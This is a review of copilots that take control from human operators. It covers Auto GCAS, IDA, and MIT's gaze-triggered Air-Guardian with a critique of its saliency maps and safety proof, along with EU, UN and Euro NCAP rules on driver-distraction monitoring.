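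Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by one of the developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that it works, since an unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground has almost no other way to survive. Applying the cost rule would also require knowing how often the system pulled up when the pilot had the aircraft under control.

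Air forces are still adding Auto GCAS to their jets. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026). Israel has signed a contract to install it on its F-16s, the newspaper Maariv reported in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* on 2 December 2026. In Taiwan, lawmakers have pressed for faster installation since an F-16V disappeared during a training flight in January, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The Taiwanese air force says a computer failure could have caused that crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it doesn't intervene when its data is unreliable.

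Accounts differ on whether the system warns the pilot before it acts. The Taipei Times describes an alert, followed by automatic action if the pilot doesn't respond. The defence publisher Mönch describes the same sequence for the F-35, after which the system returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the F-16's version. The system does not protect against collisions with other aircraft, for which the developers built a separate system.

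### Comparing the two commands

A boundary is useful when the designer can say in advance what counts as a disaster, but in many tasks a command can be bad without crossing a boundary. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the copilot intervenes when its own command is better than the operator's for every goal she might have. IDA (interventional diffusion assistance) is the diffusion copilot used as a baseline for BRACE.

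The method starts with an expert policy that receives the goal as an input. From this expert the researchers obtain V_g(a), the score to expect if the machine carries out command a now and the expert steers towards goal g from then on. At each moment the copilot compares its command, u_c, with the operator's, u_h:

A = (1/n) Σ sign[V_g(u_c) − V_g(u_h)]

Each of the n possible goals adds +1 to the sum if the copilot's command is better for it and −1 if the operator's is. The copilot intervenes only when A = 1.

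In the cup scene, suppose the operator moves the gripper right, towards the bottle, while the copilot proposes moving left. The copilot's command is better for the cup and worse for the bottle, so A = 0 and the operator's command stands. If she is about to drive the gripper into the table, lifting it is better for both objects, so A = 1 and the copilot's command replaces hers. The assistance level γ is therefore always 0 or 1, though the copilot bases its proposal partly on the operator's command.

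This avoids the main danger of intent inference, since a wrong guess about the goal can't trigger an intervention. But one very unlikely goal can block help that would be warranted under every other goal. McMahan and colleagues suggest using a belief to remove unlikely goals, which would restore some of the danger from wrong guesses.

The rule also ignores the size of the advantage, so a copilot command that is only slightly better for every goal still replaces the operator's completely. This amounts to setting C_false to zero in the cost threshold, with no penalty for taking control away. Farhadi and colleagues, whose own copilot varies γ continuously, list such yes-or-no interventions among the weaknesses of earlier work.

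McMahan and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as a near-perfect operator alone, and at least as well as the copilot alone when the operator is about as bad as possible. Most operators are somewhere in between, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The method also scores the current command as if an expert would take over afterward, when the same operator actually continues. A fast approach that an expert could still rescue may therefore score well, even if this operator will crash.

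The researchers tested IDA on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a rocket between two flags. The copilot doesn't know which of nine landing zones is the right one. One simulated player, which mixed expert commands with random ones, landed successfully 21% of the time alone, 75% with a copilot that modified every command, and 83% with IDA. An expert player succeeded every time alone and with IDA, but only 93% of the time with the copilot that modified every command.

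In a second simulated task, an arm had to reach targets that could appear anywhere. The noisy player hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with IDA. With the constant copilot, the player hit none, perhaps because the copilot couldn't infer exactly where the target was.

Eight people then played Lunar Lander in all three conditions, without being told which one they were in.

| | Operator alone | Constant copilot | IDA |
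|---|---|---|---|
| Landed in the right place | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Landed in the wrong place | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

Players landed successfully most often with IDA, by a clear margin, and felt more in control with it than with the constant copilot. But they also crashed more than twice as often, although with eight players this difference could be due to chance. In every 100 attempts, the constant copilot led to about 28 more harmless failures than IDA and 4.6 fewer crashes. If the difference in crashes is real, the constant copilot is better whenever a crash is more than about six times as bad as a harmless failure, which is easily true of a real aircraft.

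The method also needs accurate scores for every goal, and getting them usually requires a good simulator. When the researchers trained the expert without varying its starting position, its scores were inaccurate in unfamiliar situations, and the copilot's interventions became less effective.

### Acting on what the operator has missed

Both of these grounds concern the machine and the command, but a copilot can also act on evidence about the operator. Cars that monitor drivers' eyes do this, as does a flight copilot that intervenes when it and the pilot are looking at different things. The copilot can then help before the operator makes a mistake, though where she is looking is only indirect evidence that harm will follow.

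Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested the mildest form of intervention for when an operator hasn't looked at something important. Twenty-five people, most of them students in military training, each commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles ahead of a convoy. They used supervisory control, giving the drones orders instead of steering them. An eye tracker sat in front of the main map display. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a message, changed colour or blinked only if the commander hadn't looked at the relevant area within three seconds.

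Each person did one trial with the cues and one without, and was scored on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. Overall, scores were significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only in people who did the trial without cues first. Those who had the cues first scored about the same both times.

Practice could explain this pattern. If practice and the cues each raised scores by the same amount, people who got the cues second would gain from both, while for people who got them first, the two effects would cancel out. In that case the cues do help, and the average over both orders is a fair estimate of how much. The cues might instead help only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues call for a study that gives each person only one condition, which would separate the two explanations.

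The cues didn't significantly shorten the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption. Most participants (88%) said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that information can influence people's decisions without their being aware of it, but say this needs more study. A few participants described using the messages, for example to decide which drone to move after losing another.

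The experiment also can't show that the benefit came from eye tracking. The comparison condition had no cues, so a display that showed everyone the same messages, wherever they were looking, might have worked just as well. Gaze tracking is meant to help by removing unneeded cues, and testing that would require a third condition with cues that don't depend on gaze. The tracker covered only the main display, and the researchers had to discard two people's cued trials because they couldn't calibrate the tracker properly.

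Gaze may be more useful combined with a safety boundary than by itself. Harm usually requires both a danger and an operator who doesn't deal with it, so the probability of harm is roughly the probability of a collision if nobody acts, multiplied by the probability that the operator won't act. Suppose a collision is 20% likely if nobody acts. If a driver who is watching the road fails to respond 5% of the time, the probability of harm is 1%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the copilot should wait. If she is looking away and would fail to respond 60% of the time, the probability of harm is 12%, and the copilot should act. Schwarting and colleagues cite a similar earlier car design, which passes control to and from the driver according to how attentive she is.

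The 5% is the weakest figure in the example. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 28% of the people supervising an automated car hit the obstacle while looking at it. At that rate, the probability of harm in the example would be 5.6%, and the copilot should intervene even though the driver is looking at the danger.

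## Intervening when pilot and copilot look at different things

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Air-Guardian, a copilot that uses gaze alone to decide when to take control. It compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the image that most influence its own neural network, and takes over when the two are too far apart. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and two trials of it. Its networks are small by the standards of late 2026, so the idea behind its trigger now matters more than how well it flew.

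### How Air-Guardian works

The copilot's neural network, called the guardian, learned to fly by imitation. For the simulator, the researchers trained it on two hours of expert flights until its command for each image was close to the expert's. Convolutional layers first detect features such as edges and shapes in the image. A CfC, a recurrent network that carries information from one moment to the next, then turns those features into a command.

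During a flight, the system repeats five steps:

1. The pilot gives a command, u_h, and the guardian computes its own, u_c.
2. An algorithm called VisualBackProp produces a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influenced the guardian.
3. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking in the same image.
4. The software reduces the saliency map and the gaze record to one point each.
5. If the two points are farther apart than a set threshold, the guardian takes control. Otherwise the pilot keeps it.

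Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA presented *VisualBackProp* as a tool for debugging networks that steer cars. Each convolutional layer produces a set of grids with high numbers wherever it has detected something. The algorithm averages these into one grid per layer. It enlarges the deepest grid, which is coarse but contains the least irrelevant detail, and multiplies it cell by cell with the grid of the layer before. It repeats this with the result until it reaches the size of the original image. A pixel in the final map is bright only if every layer responded strongly at that place. Producing one map took 2 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for an established alternative, so the method is fast enough to use in flight.

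The point that stands for each map is its weighted centre:

d = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i

Here x_i is the position of pixel i and w_i is its brightness in the map. The switch, I, is 1 when the distance between the two centres exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The equation printed in the paper reverses this rule, so the guardian would take over when the centres are close together. This must be a misprint, because the text and the proof both use the rule given here.

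A quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, then sets the command. In simplified form, it chooses the u that minimizes

q_h ‖u − u_h‖² + I × q_c ‖u − u_c‖²

over the next several steps, within limits on what the aircraft may do. The weights q_h and q_c set how much each party's command counts. When I = 0, the best choice is the pilot's command. When I = 1 and no limit applies, the best choice is a linear blend with an assistance level γ of q_c / (q_h + q_c). In the simulator, however, the command was always entirely the pilot's or entirely the guardian's. That version is closer to traded control than to the shared control that the program allows.

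### The simulator and drone trials

| | Simulated aircraft | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fly through a canyon and collect waypoints | Fly to a red camping chair |
| Participants | 6 | 6 |
| Flights per person | 10 alone, 10 with the guardian | 8 alone, 8 with the guardian |
| Source of the pilot's attention map | Eye tracker | Apparently a network that imitates one pilot |
| Results alone | 46% collisions, score 0.31 | Maximum deviation 1.03, top speed 1.56 |
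| Results with the guardian | 23% collisions, score 0.49 | Maximum deviation 0.86, top speed 1.10 |

Yin and colleagues chose simulator participants who had not trained for the task, because the guardian's limited training left it no better than a professional pilot. The trial is therefore evidence about helping novices.

The researchers report a p-value of 0.0004 for the drop in collisions. If the percentages are shares of 60 flights in each condition, they mean about 28 and 14 crashes, and a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.007. Even this comparison treats ten flights by the same person as independent. The drop is probably real, but six people are too few to estimate its size well. The paper also doesn't give the order of the flights, so practice may have contributed.

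In the drone trial, deviation means the greatest distance from a straight line between the start and the chair. The evidence is strong for lower speed but weak for a straighter path, where an unpaired test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.16. Comparing each participant with themselves could lower that value. Yin and colleagues take both results to mean a smaller risk of hitting obstacles. The speed may also have been lower just because the guardian had learned to fly more slowly than the participants did.

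The two trials also differ in what they can show about gaze. For the drone, the researchers first used the saliency map of a second network, trained on one pilot's flights, as a substitute for the pilot's attention. They then flew with an eye tracker but reported those flights in a supplement, so the drone results in the main paper appear to come from the substitute. With the substitute, both maps depend on the drone's camera, so where the pilot looked could not directly affect the trigger. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* says the system uses eye tracking to determine human attention and doesn't mention the substitute.

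Neither trial included flights by the guardian alone, so the results don't show that comparing attention helped. If the guardian never crashed and the danger was spread evenly over each simulated flight, taking control at random moments for 58% of the time would have reduced collisions from 46% to 23%. The paper plots the interventions during one flight but doesn't report how long the guardian was in control on average. A fair test of the trigger would compare it with random takeovers of the same total length. The researchers also adjusted the threshold during the experiments to balance the pilot's control against performance, which may have made the results look better than a threshold fixed in advance would have.

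### The argument behind the trigger

The case for taking over when attention differs depends on four premises:

1. The guardian attends to what a good pilot should look at.
2. Its saliency map shows what drives its commands.
3. A pilot who looks elsewhere will give a worse command.
4. The guardian would fly better at that moment.

Some evidence suggests that a trained network attends to the right things. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the saliency maps of game-playing agents with a model of where expert players look. Across six Atari games, the average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the agents' scores rose with it. Expert gaze is also useful for learning to fly. In *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing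 agents* (2022), a simulated racing drone performed better when its controller used a model of where 18 human pilots had looked.

But a correlation of 0.32 leaves large differences between agents and experts, some of which depend on how the agent is designed. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained to value distant rewards attended to things like the number of lives left, which people rarely look at because they can remember them. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent that gave distant rewards less weight attended to an approaching enemy, as people do, and scored 15% higher than the standard agent, which attended to its oxygen supply.

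For Air-Guardian itself, the evidence is a few example images. In one, the CfC network's map clearly highlights a waypoint, while the map of another common type of recurrent network has many bright spots. Yin and colleagues accept that another type of guardian would need a more complicated trigger, so they chose the CfC network partly because its maps suited the method.

### Whether the saliency map can be trusted

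The best evidence for VisualBackProp comes from an experiment on PilotNet, NVIDIA's network for steering cars. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) took 200 road images and shifted only the regions that VisualBackProp marked as important, plus a 30-pixel margin. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted everything else. So the marked regions controlled most of the steering in that network.

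However, the map doesn't show what the network does with those regions. The calculation, as Bojarski, Firner and colleagues define it, uses only the convolutional layers, so two networks with identical convolutional layers would have identical maps even if their later layers made one turn left and the other right. In Air-Guardian, those later layers include the CfC network that produces the command. The CfC network can affect the map only through what the convolutional layers learn during training.

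Other kinds of saliency map have failed more basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one. The two methods that passed were plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel alters the output, and Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The study did not test VisualBackProp, but because of how that method works, its map could not change until the random numbers reached the convolutional layers.

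Later work has weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to have a known right answer. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise score very well, because one random map doesn't resemble another. They also point out that randomizing the later layers should leave a map partly unchanged. If the early layers ignore the grass in an image, randomizing the later layers can't make the network respond to it.

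Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image and measured how much the output changed. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test, reversing the earlier ranking. But according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results of blurring tests depend on choices such as the size of each altered patch and what replaces it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still have no practical use.

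Experiments on agents that act are the most relevant to a copilot. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, whose saliency map often highlighted the score on the screen. When they altered the displayed score in several ways, the agent earned less, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness in the map followed almost the same pattern as before. A trigger based on that map would have missed the change in behaviour. They also examined 46 claims that other papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and only three had any further experimental support.

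The opposite failure is also possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which researchers altered saliency maps without changing the network's predictions. In Air-Guardian, such a change could move the weighted centre and cause a takeover even though the guardian's command stayed the same. A larger guardian would probably fly better, but its maps might be no more reliable, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) suggests.

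### When a different gaze is harmless

The weighted centre discards most of the information in the guardian's map, even if the map is perfect. Suppose an image is 800 pixels wide and the map has two equally bright spots, on canyon walls at 200 and 600 pixels. The centre is at 400, in the empty gap between the walls. A pilot who looks there matches the guardian exactly, while one who looks at either wall is 200 pixels away.

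Faint brightness elsewhere in the map also moves the centre. If a waypoint at 700 pixels has 60% of the total brightness and the other 40% is spread evenly over the image, the centre is at 580. A pilot looking straight at the waypoint would be looking 120 pixels away from the centre. The method therefore needs a network that highlights a single place.

A pilot may also have good reason to look somewhere else, such as at a fuel gauge, which the forward camera does not show. Dolan (2026), in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*, reports that gaze alone can distinguish the pilot who is flying from the one who is monitoring. A guardian trained on pilots who were flying could therefore classify correct monitoring as a lapse.

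Skill affects gaze. In *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025), expert pilots spent 13% of their time looking at the vertical speed indicator and novices spent 5%. But the experts varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 percentage points, so some of them must have looked at it about as little as novices did. In the drone-command experiment by Jei and colleagues, though, people who looked longer and more often at the critical areas of the display tended to perform worse, possibly because they were struggling to understand what they saw.

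Matching attention does not ensure a good command either. For each of five games, Guo and colleagues collected 100 moments just before an agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention was closer to the human pattern at those moments than in ordinary play. In one case the agent attended to a ghost, as a person would, and then ran into it. Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in which attention clearly matched less well before a failure.

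### Who should fly after a mismatch

A mismatch in attention does not show whether the pilot or the guardian is wrong. Guo and colleagues also tested the agents on late game stages that the agents had never reached. In Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, the match with human attention fell sharply. In one scene, the agent attended to a familiar ladder and missed a new kind of enemy that the model of human attention picked out.

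A network trained on a few hours of flying is most likely to attend to the wrong thing when something unfamiliar appears, while an experienced pilot will probably look straight at it. Air-Guardian's rule would transfer control to the machine in that case. The rule makes more sense when the pilot is a novice and the situation resembles the guardian's training, as in the simulator trial. A copilot could reduce the problem by first checking whether the image is unlike its training data and, if so, leaving the pilot in control.

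### The stability proof

Yin and colleagues also present a proof that their rule keeps the aircraft safe. They assume that the aircraft stays safe whenever the guardian flies it, and that some correction to the guardian's command, varying smoothly with the image, is also safe. They treat the pilot's command as the guardian's command plus such a correction, and conclude that if the two attention maps are similar, the pilot's command is as good as the guardian's.

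This doesn't follow, because a safe correction can exist without the pilot's correction being safe. To close this gap, the proof treats each attention map as a gradient, so that similar maps would mean that the two commands respond similarly to the image. But VisualBackProp passes values back through the network instead of computing a gradient, as Bojarski, Firner and colleagues state, and a record of where someone's eyes point isn't a gradient either.

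Even real gradients would not be enough. Suppose the waypoint is x degrees to the right of the aircraft's nose. The guardian turns 2x degrees to the right, and the pilot turns 2x + 30 degrees. Both commands change by 2 degrees for every degree the waypoint moves, so their gradients are identical. But the pilot always turns 30 degrees too far, which could take the aircraft into the canyon wall.

The system also compares only the centres of the maps, which can coincide even when the maps are very different. A second theorem, on stability, is that the aircraft converges to its intended path. The proof assumes that every command close enough to the guardian's brings the aircraft nearer to that path, which is most of what has to be proved. The mathematics therefore gives little reason to trust the guardian more than one already did.

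Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't guarantee safety, because it doesn't check the pilot's commands when attention is aligned. A pilot who looks at the waypoint while steering into a rock keeps control. They suggest adding safety constraints to the quadratic program and using a network to estimate obstacle positions from the image.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests on a modified F-16 in which software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to stay within safety limits. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It does not need gaze data, so a copilot could use a similar system as its last defence and use gaze only to help earlier.

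### Earlier warnings and visible reasons

Help of that kind is the best argument for Air-Guardian. A pilot may be looking at the wrong thing several seconds before she gives a wrong command. Comparing attention also doesn't require knowing the distance to every obstacle, which an aircraft that navigates by camera may not have. However, neither trial measured how much earlier the guardian acted, or how often the pilot would have recovered without it. Acting earlier usually means more false alarms, which have the drawbacks described in the previous section.

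Another advantage is that the copilot can give the pilot a reason she can check. A display could show her that the guardian was responding to a waypoint on the right while she was looking at the left wall. Stephanie Gil, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved in the project, told MIT News that earlier intervention and easier interpretation were among the project's most interesting possibilities. MIT News also mentions feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, might show more clearly when the guardian takes control.

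Such a display would have the same weaknesses as saliency maps, but those weaknesses matter much less if the copilot only points something out. The pilot can look at the highlighted place and decide whether it matters, and the copilot doesn't have to fly better than she does. Mismatched attention is therefore a much stronger reason to cue the pilot than to take over from her.

### Later systems

Several later designs do use gaze for cues and warnings. The display tested by Jei and colleagues waited three seconds before highlighting a missed event, whereas Air-Guardian's rule, as printed, has no delay, so even a brief glance away could cause a takeover. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes gaze-based cues for when an automated car suddenly needs the driver to take over. The car would compare the driver's gaze with a saliency map of the road, then use sounds and a head-up display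 to direct attention to the hazard. The paper presents only a concept and reports no results from drivers.

In *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) use the driver's gaze to estimate what she believes about the car ahead, rather than comparing her gaze with a network's attention. Their software then compares that belief with what the car is actually doing. They assume that while the driver looks away, she imagines the other car continuing at the speed she last saw.

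A conventional collision warning sounds when the gap to the car ahead falls below a certain distance, calculated from both cars' speeds, their braking ability and the driver's reaction time. Biswas and colleagues add a term to that distance:

α × (V̂ − V)

Here V is the other car's actual speed, V̂ is the speed the driver believes it has, and α is a constant of roughly 1.8 seconds. Suppose the driver looks down when the car ahead is travelling at 25 metres a second, and it slows to 15. The warning then comes when the gap is about 18 metres longer than usual. If the car ahead speeds up instead, the term is negative and the warning comes later. Looking away therefore triggers an earlier warning only if the driver's outdated belief makes the situation seem safer than it is.

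This method uses the measured speed of another car as its reference, so it avoids the hardest problem with Air-Guardian, which is deciding whether the pilot or the copilot is right when their attention differs. It still depends on the assumption that a driver who looks at the car ahead has registered its speed, which the experiments on looking without seeing call into question.

Biswas and colleagues developed the method with recordings from 37 people who drove cars with collision warnings for four weeks. Observers had judged 92% of the 2,033 warnings to be a nuisance or a response to an unlikely crash. The researchers selected 60 episodes, 32 of them with a distracted driver, and asked three observers whether and when a warning should have sounded. They report that accounting for the driver's attention may reduce false alarms and improve timing. They tested the method only by replaying this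 small, hand-picked set of recordings, so no driver has responded to the new warnings.

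## How cars respond to drivers who look away

Cars on sale mostly use a simpler rule than the collision warning that Biswas and colleagues designed. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the mirrors, the instrument panel and her lap. A timer starts when her gaze enters a zone that counts as looking away. If the timer runs out, the car warns her, then warns her more insistently. A car that can steer itself may eventually stop on its own.

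Identifying the zone a driver is looking at requires much less accuracy than identifying the object. Cao and colleagues describe an early system that sorted gaze into just six regions, including the windscreen, the rear-view mirror and the instrument panel. A tracker with an error of 5 degrees often can't identify which pedestrian a driver is looking at, but it can usually detect whether she is looking at the road or her lap.

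The camera has to follow the driver's eyes as well as the head. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the organisation that awards European cars their safety stars, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A driver who reads a phone in her lap while facing forward makes a lizard movement, which software that tracks only the head will miss.

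### From the first glance to the stop

Suppose a driver is on a motorway at 120 km/h with her hands on the wheel while the car steers and controls its speed. She looks down to read a message. UN Regulation 171 covers such systems, which assist continuously while the driver remains responsible. Its original text, published on EUR-Lex in 2024, sets a maximum time for each stage of the car's response.

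| Time since she looked down | Distance travelled | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 167 m | Asked her to look at the road, normally with a message and a sound or vibration |
| 8 s | 267 m | Made the request more intense |
| 13 s | 433 m | Told her to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately |
| 18 s | 600 m | Started to bring itself to a safe stop |

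Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages. A car that can propose a lane change to the driver and then make it must be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane before it stops on a motorway. After more than one such stop in a journey, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from switching the system on again until she restarts the car.

The car also times how long the driver's hands are off the wheel. Once she lets go, it has at most 5 seconds to ask her to hold the wheel again, or 10 if it can confirm that she isn't looking away. It must add a sound or vibration no more than 10 seconds after this request.

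The first two stages end when the driver looks up, but the third ends only when the driver takes control. Under the regulation, a look back at the road counts only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds. If that were the only safeguard, a driver could repeatedly look down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2, watching the road 4% of the time without getting a warning. Manufacturers therefore have to deal with repeated short glances, but the regulation lets them choose how. They could, for example, require a longer look at the road.

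### The distraction warning in every new EU car

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have had to include a distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Newly approved models had needed one since July 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) requires the car to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds to either limit in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. The driver can switch the warning off, but it turns back on the next time she starts the car.

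Under the two limits, a car at 49 km/h can travel 82 metres before the warning, while one at 50 km/h can travel only 49 metres. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, objects that the lower speed range is typical of built-up areas, where pedestrians and cyclists are most common. He works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group that lobbied for stricter limits.

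The warning also covers only part of the car's interior. The zone that starts the timer lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. A screen 70 centimetres in front of her is inside the zone only if it is at least 40 centimetres below her eyes. If it is 25 centimetres below them, she can scroll through a playlist indefinitely without a warning, and she can also stare out of a side window at an accident. Mütze concludes that systems meeting only the minimum are "virtually useless", because drivers often use touchscreens and phones at dashboard height. This is a little too harsh, since the official tests include the infotainment display if it is low enough, and the zone covers a phone in the lap, which is a real danger. But the rule gives manufacturers a reason to mount screens higher, outside the zone.

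Approval tests are also easier than everyday driving. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Regulation 183, which is based on the EU's rule, in March 2026.

When a driver switches on assisted steering with its own monitoring, the car may turn the distraction warning off. On the motorway, a driver steering by herself would get a warning after looking away for 3.5 seconds, but with assistance the limit is 5 seconds. Mütze traces the longer limit to the extra 1.5 seconds that the EU rule reserves for exceptional conditions, which Regulation 171 in effect grants all the time. A glance away is less dangerous while the car keeps its lane and distance, but only until the system fails, when the driver most needs the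 time lost to the later warning.

Regulation 171 is stricter about where the driver may look. Manufacturers decide which areas are relevant to driving and when, but they can't include the dashboard or the instrument panel. A long look at a high-mounted screen therefore starts the timer in an assisted car, even if the screen shows a map.

### Hands off the wheel

Countries have amended Regulation 171 twice to let the car do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes the first set of amendments, which allows approval of systems that start manoeuvres by themselves or skip requests to hold the wheel. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that by November 2025 BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for hands-off driving under the regulation.

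A UN committee adopted the second set of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29* (2026). Under the draft described in ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the car can overtake without the driver's confirmation on motorways and other roads, including in cities. The driver can take her hands off the wheel only on motorways. Countries have six months to object before amendments take effect, so this set was not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

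These changes make the camera more important, because when a driver's hands are off the wheel, her gaze is the main evidence that she is supervising. A driver with her hands on the wheel is at least holding the controls if the software misreads her gaze. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that at the January 2026 drafting session, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that the new permissions would bring assistance too close to automated driving.

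### How Euro NCAP awards points

Manufacturers want good safety ratings from Euro NCAP, although it can't forbid the sale of a car. Distraction and drowsiness alerts were worth two points in those ratings until 2025, Auto Express reports. Driver monitoring has been worth 25 points since 2026.

| Driver's state | Points | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 5 | One look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
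| Short distraction | 5 | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Phone use | 5 | Repeated looks at a phone |
| Impairment | 4 | Drowsiness, or the effects of alcohol or drugs |
| Microsleep | 2 | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | 2 | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
| Unresponsiveness | 2 | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning, or eyes closed for at least 6 seconds |

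The rule on short distraction covers drivers who keep looking up before a timer runs out. If a driver alternates 2.5 seconds on a screen with one second on the road, no single look at the screen is long enough to trigger a warning. After 13 seconds, the driver has looked away for 10 seconds in total, and the car should then respond unless it treats one second as enough to take in the traffic.

A car that earned every point would also react sooner to the driver with the phone. It would warn her by the fourth second, classify her as unresponsive by the seventh and begin an emergency stop by about the twelfth, compared with the eighteenth under Regulation 171.

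For any kind of distraction, a car can earn at most half the points by warning the driver. The rest depend on changes to its other safety systems. Within one second of the driver looking away, the car must set its collision warning or automatic braking to act at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, which is 6.7 metres at 120 km/h. For looks at the mirrors or instruments, which are part of driving, the car earns nothing for a warning, and all the points are for adjusting the safety systems.

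Making the brake more sensitive when the driver looks away is a better use of gaze than a timer that triggers warnings. Each mistaken warning interrupts the driver, whereas a more sensitive brake does nothing unless there is also something to hit. Euro NCAP is thus rewarding a response whose false alarms do almost no harm. The same logic applies to lane-keeping, which the car can make less intrusive while the driver is attentive.

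Euro NCAP also requires the system to work across ages, sexes and skin tones, and for drivers with clear glasses or beards. If dark sunglasses or a hat blocks the camera's view, the car may stop monitoring but must notify the driver within ten seconds. The driver can't lower the system's sensitivity or switch it off with a single quick press. To discourage excessive warnings, Euro NCAP can withhold points if a road test reveals serious problems with driver acceptance (*Driver Monitoring Test Procedure*, 2026).

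### Whether monitoring works

Before Regulation 171, European rules required assisted cars to check only for hands on the wheel. According to Mütze, the rules allowed 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning, 30 before a sound and about a minute before the system switched itself off. At 120 km/h, a car travels two kilometres in a minute. In some cars, a weight hung on the wheel was enough to pass the check. Even a real hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, since the driver can hold a phone in the other.

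Mütze cites research as evidence that assistance makes drivers less attentive. In one study, drivers who had used such systems before were almost twice as likely to be distracted with assistance on as when driving manually. In another, drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used the technology. The first study could overstate the effect of assistance, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may do so on quiet roads, where they would look away anyway. The second result is harder to explain this way, because the behaviour increased with use. Neither study measures how well cameras prevent these behaviours.

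The usual argument for short time limits comes from a 2006 study that recorded people's everyday driving. Mütze reports that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, and concludes that the limit should be two seconds. But according to a background review for the European Commission, the study's measure was more than two seconds in total within a six-second window. Three glances of 0.8 seconds each would exceed that total, but none would trigger a two-second limit on single glances. The finding therefore supports adding up glances, as Euro NCAP does, at least as much as it supports a shorter timer. A limit of two seconds in six would also produce many warnings on ordinary drives, which could lead drivers to ignore them or switch them off.

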